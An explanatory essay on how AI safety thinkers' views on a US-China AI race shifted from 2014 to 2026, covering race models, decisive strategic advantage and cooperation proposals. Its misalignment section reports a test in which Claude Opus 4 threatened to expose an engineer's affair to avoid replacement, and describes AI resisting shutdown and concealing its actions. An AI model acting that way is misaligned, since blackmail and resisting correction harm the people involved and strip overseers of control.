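# How AI Safety Thinkers' Views on a National AI Race Changed, 2014–2026

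## What is a national AI race, and whose views are traced here?

A national AI race is a competition between states, or between companies that states back, to reach advanced artificial intelligence before a rival does. The phrase now nearly always refers to the United States and China. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Estimates of when either will arrive differ by decades. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts yielded a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that survey and adds that many people now expect AGI within ten years, while a few think it is already here.

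People who worry about an AI catastrophe have argued over a national AI race since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. At that time, the best-known of them treated a race as a danger in itself. Ten years later, some prominent figures, especially at the AI company Anthropic, held that democracies must stay ahead of China, while others in the same community called that position self-defeating. The disagreement stems from the beliefs that advanced AI may escape human control and that it may give overwhelming power to whoever has it first.

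### Misalignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the objectives its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise. Developers train modern systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system can end up with goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to gather resources, resist shutdown and conceal what it was doing. If it also planned better than its overseers, they could not correct it. Researchers call this loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

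Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to staged emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues cite this and similar tests in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and acknowledge that the systems lacked the ability to succeed.

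It is less clear how much such tests prove. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on eight properties that an uncontrollable system would need, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last question. Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. The evidence was mixed on autonomous replication and leaned against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, and the team chose studies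 partly for their influence, which should have favoured alarming results, but they still reached only a weak verdict. However, the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced since. The case for expecting loss of control from far stronger systems therefore still rests largely on theory, and well-informed people can disagree widely about how likely it is.

An AI system can be aligned with its developer and still be bad for everyone else. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator, for example, would be a disaster. Some people mainly fear misalignment and ask whether anyone can control advanced AI, while others are more concerned that someone like a dictator will control it.

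### Decisive strategic advantage

The fear of the dictator depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition.

The argument that AI could give a country a decisive advantage starts with AI research. As long as humans do the research, a six-month lead amounts to about six months of progress at the human pace. Once AI systems do it, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the leader accelerates before the follower and the gap widens. The leader then uses its systems to develop military capabilities, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences strong enough to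 blunt a nuclear strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

This chain could break in several places. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before its owner can exploit it, or point out that even brilliant designs must still be procured and manufactured. Rendall and colleagues report these doubts without settling them, and nobody can settle them in advance. But belief is enough for a race, because a government that thinks its rival is about to gain permanent dominance has a motive to hurry, and perhaps to attack first, even if that dominance would never have come.

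A race also does not need an aggressor. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each relies on its own strength. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) attribute competition over AI to this condition rather than to a desire for dominance. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticize this reasoning, illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle of game theory. If neither of two countries races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a country the higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs are wrong if a race also makes catastrophe more likely for the winner.

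According to Amadori and colleagues, the people most worried about dominance and those most worried about extinction agree that a misaligned superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to contain it. They disagree about whether researchers will learn to keep such a system under control before somebody builds it. Getting there first can make sense to someone who expects researchers to succeed in time, but someone who doesn't would expect the winner to lose control of the system.

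### Three races that share a name

The EA Forum's entry *AI race* defines an AI race broadly, as a competition between teams to develop advanced AI first. (The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) The definition covers both companies and countries, and writers often shift from one to the other.

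Companies race for customers, investment and the prestige of reaching AGI. The usual fear is that a firm will spend less on safety to finish before a rival, which Bostrom and two colleagues modeled formally. In January 2023 a post on the EA Forum relayed a New York Times report that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI because of competition from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A government can, in principle, slow a race among its own companies by binding them all to the same rules.

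States have no such referee, and a race between them can end in war. People disagree about whether one is under way, and one side can start a race by insisting that it is already in one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun.

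The third race is between capability work and safety work, and it could be lost even in a world with one AI company and one government. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability is the effort to understand what goes on inside a model. He bet that it would become a reliable way of diagnosing problems within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, then, such AI could arrive years before interpretability was reliable.

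It matters which race a speaker means, because a remedy for one can make another worse. OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted training material would hurt America's chances against China. This treats a domestic rule, which would also bind OpenAI's American competitors, as a matter of national rivalry. A country that drops safety rules to beat a foreign rival may win the race between states while AI capabilities get ahead of safety. Those who favour speed answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon need them as research assistants, so slowing the frontier would slow safety work as well. If they are right, delay helps safety less than it seems to.

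### Who counts as an AI safety thinker

"AI safety thinkers" here means people whose stated main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, a research centre on threats to humanity's long-term survival, until it closed in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical alignment research and turned towards policy and public communication from 2023. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

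Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which for most of its history spent the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it had directed more than $4 billion to several causes, including AI safety. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to its growing work with other donors. The companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Both began with safety as part of their stated purpose and are now among the main competitors.

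That last fact makes the field's boundary contentious. Amodei signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Many in the field think this qualifies them as part of it, while others see them as the people causing the problem. One commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Amodei "one of the most responsible parties for causing the race conditions". Another LessWrong user dismissed most professed concern among people who support racing as insincere. Sincerity is hard to check from outside, which is a reason to go by what people say their main concern is. But the field's views on racing look much steadier if everyone who runs or works for an AI company is left out.

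### The range of stances

Tegmark sorts the field into two camps in his post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025): those who want to race to superintelligence safely, and those who don't want to race to it at all. The division is real but coarse. Five positions, from the most restrictive to the least, capture more of the disagreement:

- Mutual halt. All leading developers stop, under an agreement that each side can verify. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at MIRI, want governments to build an "off switch" now and use it later, for a halt that might last decades.
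- Cooperation first. Governments put agreements and joint safety work ahead of speed, and try to persuade the rival not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold this view.
- Lead as a fallback. Coordination is the goal, but nobody careful should stop alone while it is missing. A commenter under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* summed it up: "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop".
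- Lead as the plan. Democracies should get ahead on purpose and bargain from there. Amodei's entente strategy of 2024 is the best-known version.
- Race at full speed. Anything that slows development is a handicap. Senator Ted Cruz, whom *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Politicians and investors take this line far more often than safety thinkers do.

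Neighbouring positions can be hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who treats the lead as a fallback and someone who treats it as the plan may both support limits on chip sales to China this year, and disagree only when Beijing offers a deal. Deterrence doesn't fit on the line. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a world in which states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which slows everyone down without an agreement.

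A person's position depends heavily on how hard they think alignment is, how soon they expect AGI, and whether they believe China would keep an agreement. A change in any of these beliefs can move someone along the list even if their values stay the same.

### How a field's view can shift

A field can appear to change its mind in three ways, one of which is that individuals change theirs. One LessWrong user commented on Tegmark's post that his view had once been "let's build it before someone evil", and that he gave it up when he realised how hard alignment is. He moved away from racing, whereas the field as a whole is supposed to have moved towards it.

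The balance of views in a field can also shift because people join or leave. If 20 of the 100 people in a field favour a lead over China, and 50 newcomers arrive who all favour it, the share rises from 20% to 47% without anyone changing their mind. Departures can shift the balance too. A member of the effective altruism movement who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on its forum concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement was in the racing camp, and said they no longer really identified with it.

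Alternatively, some people may gain influence while the number on each side stays the same. The same member complained that the racing camp held most of the movement's money and power. That is one person's impression, unsupported by figures, but influence could plausibly shift this way. The head of a company worth many billions reaches a larger audience than an institute researcher, regardless of whose view is more common among their colleagues.

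Public statements can be misleading evidence that someone's views have changed. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. None did, although several had signed the 2023 warning about extinction. This may show where they stand on racing, but signing in 2025 meant endorsing much more than signing in 2023 did. One LessWrong commenter who signed in 2023 said he would have signed again without the clause on public support, which he objected to because he distrusted direct democracy.

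## What did the "racing to the precipice" warning say?

The year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published a mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*. They assumed that the first true AI would be very powerful and asked how much safety rational teams would give up to build it first. They found that competition can push teams into risks they would have no reason to take alone, and in the worst case into taking no precautions at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished the model in *AI & Society* and added to the abstract that its practical lessons depend on the results holding up in more realistic models.

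### The model

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and then only that team's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance the project succeeds and a 30% chance of disaster.

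A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team's capability is random, and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1 point. If µ is 10, capabilities usually differ by more than that, so recklessness rarely changes the winner, but if µ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal and the most reckless one wins.

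The teams then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They could get there gradually, with each team lowering its safety level a little in response to the others.

### What raises and lowers the danger

The result depends on what the teams know. The algebra is shortest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Then all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity. The cost is the same tiny amount of extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

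*s* = µ / (enmity × *n*)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, both choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak teams gamble. If everybody knows everything, the winner's safety depends only on how far ahead it is. The formulas for the three situations yield these chances of disaster:

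| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity and falls as capability matters more (a higher µ). It also generally rises with the number of teams, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

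The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" describes as surprising the finding that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support a narrower claim. Ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be either better or worse than private knowledge, as the second and third rows of the table show. When knowledge is private, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. When it is public, a close second is enough to make the leader reckless, however strong both are. As µ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public knowledge ends up more dangerous.

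Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested steering research towards kinds of AI where cutting corners gains little, building trust between groups and nations, and encouraging projects to merge. They were more tentative about whether teams should share information, because secrecy could make some races safer but would make trust harder to build. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom took up the related worry that publishing code and research could make a race so close that no team could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down.

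### How a lead buys safety

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by going below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking would then be worth just under *s* − 0.2 to it, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing would be worth 0.5 × *s*, since the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the trailing team values that success at half. The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as losing is worth at least as much. The two are equal when

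*s* − 0.2 = 0.5 × *s*

which gives *s* = 0.4. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the trailing team could overtake at just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. If it chose 0.3, it would run a higher risk for nothing, because it was already winning.

With any gap and any enmity, the same steps give

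leader's safety = gap / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 or more therefore brings full safety, and a gap of zero brings none. So although the model is a warning against races, it also implies that a team far enough ahead can afford to be careful. People who later argued for a democratic lead relied on the same idea.

The model gives them only limited support, though. Its formula is the same whoever leads, so a large Chinese lead would be as safe as a large American one, and any preference between them needs a separate argument. The gap also comes from chance, and nobody in the model can work to widen it, so the model doesn't show whether trying to get ahead is wise. Halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, and in reality some ways of getting ahead would also make the rival more hostile. If a government widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity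 rose from 0.5 to 0.75 as a result, the leader's safety would still be 0.4.

The practical size of a 0.5 gap is also hard to judge. Capability and safety share a scale, so such a gap is an advantage equal to half the speed a project would lose by taking complete precautions. Nobody knows what complete precautions for a superintelligence would be, or how much they would slow a project down.

### What the model leaves out

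The race in the model ends when one team wins, so a team that finishes six months later with a less carefully built system poses no danger, although in reality it might. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real company or government could become more careful after a frightening incident, or less careful after a rival's breakthrough.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everybody, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. That assumption fits human extinction but not a smaller accident that ruins only the firm responsible. *To regulate or not* (2019) modelled the smaller kind of accident in a race over many rounds, where unsafe developers move faster and bear the risk themselves.

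In the model, precautions only slow a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned this in a comment on the similar model in Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reproduces his comment. He pointed out that customers may reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If so, firms would invest in safety out of self-interest. One reader replied that this should not change where people direct their efforts, because the cases worth worrying about are those where self-interest does not help. The reply seems right up to a point. A race puts pressure only on precautions that slow a team down, and Brundage's examples show that there may be fewer of these than the model implies, but not that there are none.

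Finally, the competitors are "teams", which can be companies or countries. They differ only in capability, have no laws or treaties to follow, and cannot attack one another.

### Later models of races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states and added luck. A higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it, and how much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 88% of the time at a decisiveness of 10. When decisiveness is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety is again the gap divided by enmity.

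Races are safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. As decisiveness approaches zero, leaving the outcome to luck, both states choose full safety. Luck also changes the finding about information. In one simulated race with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state might gamble if it only suspects it is far behind, but not if it knows.

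Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that accurate public information might have prevented that buildup. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which showed that the two countries were close, also set off a race. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

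Two of their other results bear on a contest between democracies and autocracies. First, if the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The second result assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, as some research on wartime casualties suggests. A democracy then chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners itself.

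*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when a race unfolds over time, how safe a lead is depends on the rival. A trailing state that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a lead over it is fairly safe. A trailing state that is very hostile and not far behind will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Staying ahead of a capable and hostile rival is therefore less reassuring than in the 2013 formula, in which a larger gap always helps. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because states become more willing to use it. *The IAEA Solution* examines another option, in which the leader shares technical knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint, but whether this can work also depends on the size of the gap.

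Later modellers disagree most about whether fear of catastrophe can hold states back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it cannot. A catastrophe harms a state that held back as much as the one that went ahead, so the harm cancels out when each state compares racing with holding back. The states therefore race however large the catastrophe would be.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses removes its own contribution to the risk, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. What happens next depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, and on how far apart the states are:

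- If the catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
- If they fear defeat more, both race. This is likeliest when they are neck and neck.
- In some cases each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, so diplomacy decides the outcome.
- In others the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

The last case challenges the idea that a lead makes restraint safe, because the careful leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to get ahead. Pausing is more attractive when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, or when the prize for coming first is smaller.

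The 2013 model can also represent states that fear extinction far more than defeat. Suppose a state values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and extinction at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is worth 0 and victory 1, defeat is worth 0.9 and enmity is only 0.1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead can then take full safety precautions. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with extinction, so a government that took extinction seriously would have low enmity even towards a country it hated. People who expect a race and people who think states could stop disagree largely about what governments believe, or could come to believe, about the danger.

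Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, statements by researchers and opinion polls as evidence that the perceived danger is rising. These show the views of scientists and the American public, which may differ from those of the governments in Washington and Beijing. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium that the paper defends. Their assumption that racing carries a fixed 15% risk also matters, because in the 2013 model the risk grows as the race tightens, and that is what makes a close race so dangerous.

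Whether firms race may depend as much on what they expect of each other as on the payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete halt to full speed, while safety research advances. When the danger is moderate, both racing and moving at the pace of safety research are stable outcomes, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour restraint. But a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

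### Bostrom's case for collaboration

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a simple version of the 2013 model to introduce what he called a race dynamic, and he proposed collaboration as a way to avert it. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 28*, he thought collaboration would increase safety, slow progress to leave time for considered responses, reduce the damage from conflict over the race, spread ideas about safety and distribute the benefits more fairly.

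He argued that rivals might find it easier to agree on sharing than they expect, because resources are worth less to people who already have plenty, though this could change if resources could one day buy things people never tire of, such as extra years of life. He also thought that collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who would gain most from going alone. However, governments have little reason to negotiate over a technology they don't yet consider important. For now, he proposed that people endorse a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and according to widely shared ethical ideals. He thought an international project might come later, and that it might need to be almost completely cut off from the outside world for security.

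Bostrom took the idea of a decisive strategic advantage very seriously, and he saw it as a reason for rivals to join forces. Brundage replied that much of this depended on AI improving quickly once it reached a certain point, and that a secretive international project would make much less sense if progress were slow. A software developer in the reading group doubted that such a project would work at all, because small teams of people who know each other well write the best software and large collaborations tend to run late.

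Another reader thought that everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share. This reader thought the only hope was to entangle the parties so early and so deeply that none could win by cheating. Bostrom also wanted an early start, but the principle doesn't entangle anyone. It describes what superintelligence should be for but leaves open who may build it and how quickly, so a government could sincerely endorse it and still race, believing that its own victory would be best for humanity.

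## What did AI safety researchers say about racing between 2014 and 2022?

Bostrom's common good principle reached a wider audience in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California and asked the participants to agree on principles for AI. The institute surveyed them and kept 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. Under the last, which closely follows Bostrom's, people should develop superintelligence for "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

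Over the next five years, opposition to racing became a norm among people worried about AI risk. A leading company wrote it into its charter, and academics studied how to uphold it. But much of this work was about companies, and little of it dealt with rivals who refused to cooperate.

### Cooperation between companies

Two of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mention races. Number 5 reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Number 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The Future of Life Institute (2017) wrote in a note attached to an article about the principles that number 18 concerns only those weapons, while number 5 concerns companies. Neither principle covered a race between states to build AGI.

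Supporters of the race avoidance principle doubted that anyone could enforce it. In Ariel Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), Susan Craw, a professor of AI, said that policing it would be difficult except through "people accepting the principle". The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that AI researchers, who come from many fields, would need a shared culture first. Conn also quoted Elon Musk: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." She pointed out that the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible development, had mostly Western members, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up.

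The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety is simply selfish, because it only makes sense for someone who expects to get most of the benefits. But in the 2013 race model, high enmity also leads teams to cut corners. A team might fear that a rival's victory would be bad for everyone, and a rule against selfishness would give that team no reason to slow down.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

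Armstrong and colleagues had wanted projects to merge, and in this clause of its Charter OpenAI promised to do something similar. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to success. In a tight race, each project might believe it was about to win, so the clause would be weakest where the 2013 model predicts the most danger. It also didn't apply to a rival that OpenAI distrusted. The Charter doesn't mention states, so it is unclear whether a Chinese government project could ever have qualified.

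Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's impact on society. People later made much the same argument for a democratic lead, saying that those who want AGI to go well have to be at the front. OpenAI could consistently hold both views by competing until the trigger and then stopping, but its efforts to stay at the front would also push its rivals to hurry. It later cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in 2026 dropped the commitment.

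Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why companies that want to be careful might still fail to be. They believed many companies would prefer a level of risk close to what is best for society, but that each needs some assurance that the others will hold back too. They listed five things that make cooperation easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits another's restraint, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

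Small changes to the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how these factors work. In that game, each company gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose racing alone earns only 2.5, perhaps because customers punish carelessness. A company should then be careful if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be, and race otherwise. If being careful alone earned 1 instead of 0, 67% would be enough. So companies can make cooperation more likely without changing anyone's values, by reducing how much a company loses when it is the only careful one.

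Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, put more weight on values in a 2017 paper about promoting beneficial AI. He distinguished measures that constrain or reward researchers from measures that make them want to build beneficial AI. He thought the second kind mattered at least as much, because researchers' attitudes can determine whether rules and incentives work.

Others organised workshops on the problem. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) reported on a workshop about how to avoid a winner-takes-all race to AGI. They feared such a race would encourage key players to break their agreements and skimp on safety. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who worked at the AI company GoodAI, followed this with another workshop and a public challenge to find solutions, but warned that they might not find an optimal one.

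### Races between states

Brian Tomasik discussed the role of governments earlier and more directly than most. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that he updated until 2016, he argued that governments would probably build AGI first. He expected the US military to take over a private project once it looked powerful enough, unless progress was too sudden or the developers stayed hidden or fled to a safe country. He called AI "the ultimate arms race" because whoever built it first could take over the world, and he thought a race between the United States and China was a reasonable possibility.

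Tomasik wanted governments to prepare for this with better treaties, stronger international institutions and research on verification (ways for each side to check that the other is complying). He also hoped that weaker nationalism would help, since people who don't care which country wins have no reason to race. But he was not confident, and cited a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build. Tomasik thought global unification might be the best hope, though he didn't want to rely on it.

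Tomasik also worried that writing about the danger could help start a race. A friend had suggested that governments might begin racing sooner if they took the idea seriously. He thought this risk was fairly small, partly because powerful AI was already familiar from films and partly because governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate. He also thought a race between governments could be better than one between a dozen private developers, since governments might be able to impose a moratorium on the companies.

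In support of his friend's worry, Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the government might prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first, and the risks of Chinese AI would seem far greater than those of American AI. So some people in the military already accepted the basic argument for beating China.

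Talk of an AI race had reached the wider public by the time the norm against racing took shape. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to this plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) responded to this kind of talk and separated the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of actually racing.

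In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, Thilo Hagendorff drew on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. He wrote that people who believe their country is in a race come to see safety rules and ethical questions as obstacles, and treat foreign researchers as opponents.

An actual race adds an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and it makes conflict more likely. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) explains that military AI is especially exposed to this, because intense competition can push states to deploy a system before its "break-in period" is over. Two RAND researchers, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, used that term for the period when errors and misunderstandings with a new technology are most likely. Even a race that causes no accident can end badly. In slides that the Future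 of Life Institute (2019) published, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed "What if race is won?" among his concerns and asked whether an AGI race might leave room for only one winner. That winner's power over everyone else would be a danger even if it had built its system safely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted this with the AI competition of the time, which was many competitions with different and changing leaders. AGI was still speculative, but he expected it might one day seem imminent, and noted that "beliefs matter". Part of the remedy he and Cave proposed was for the research community to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. That would do much less about a race that a rival government had really begun than about one that existed mostly in people's beliefs. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at the 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, where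 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented it.

Allan Dafoe, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, treated cooperation between states as an open question in his 2018 research agenda for AI governance. He thought AI was in some ways harder to control by agreement than other technologies. But he also saw two reasons for optimism. States might come to see an unrestricted race as a threat to their existence, and China and the West were on better terms than the parties to earlier arms races had been. He wanted researchers to design agreements, including ways for third parties to verify and enforce them, before states needed them.

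### Belfield's cautionary tales

In *Are you really in a race?* (May 2022), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield asked why people who feared an AI race might one day join one, and described two groups of scientists who did something similar with nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to act. The Manhattan Project followed, and its spending peaked at 0.4% of US GDP.

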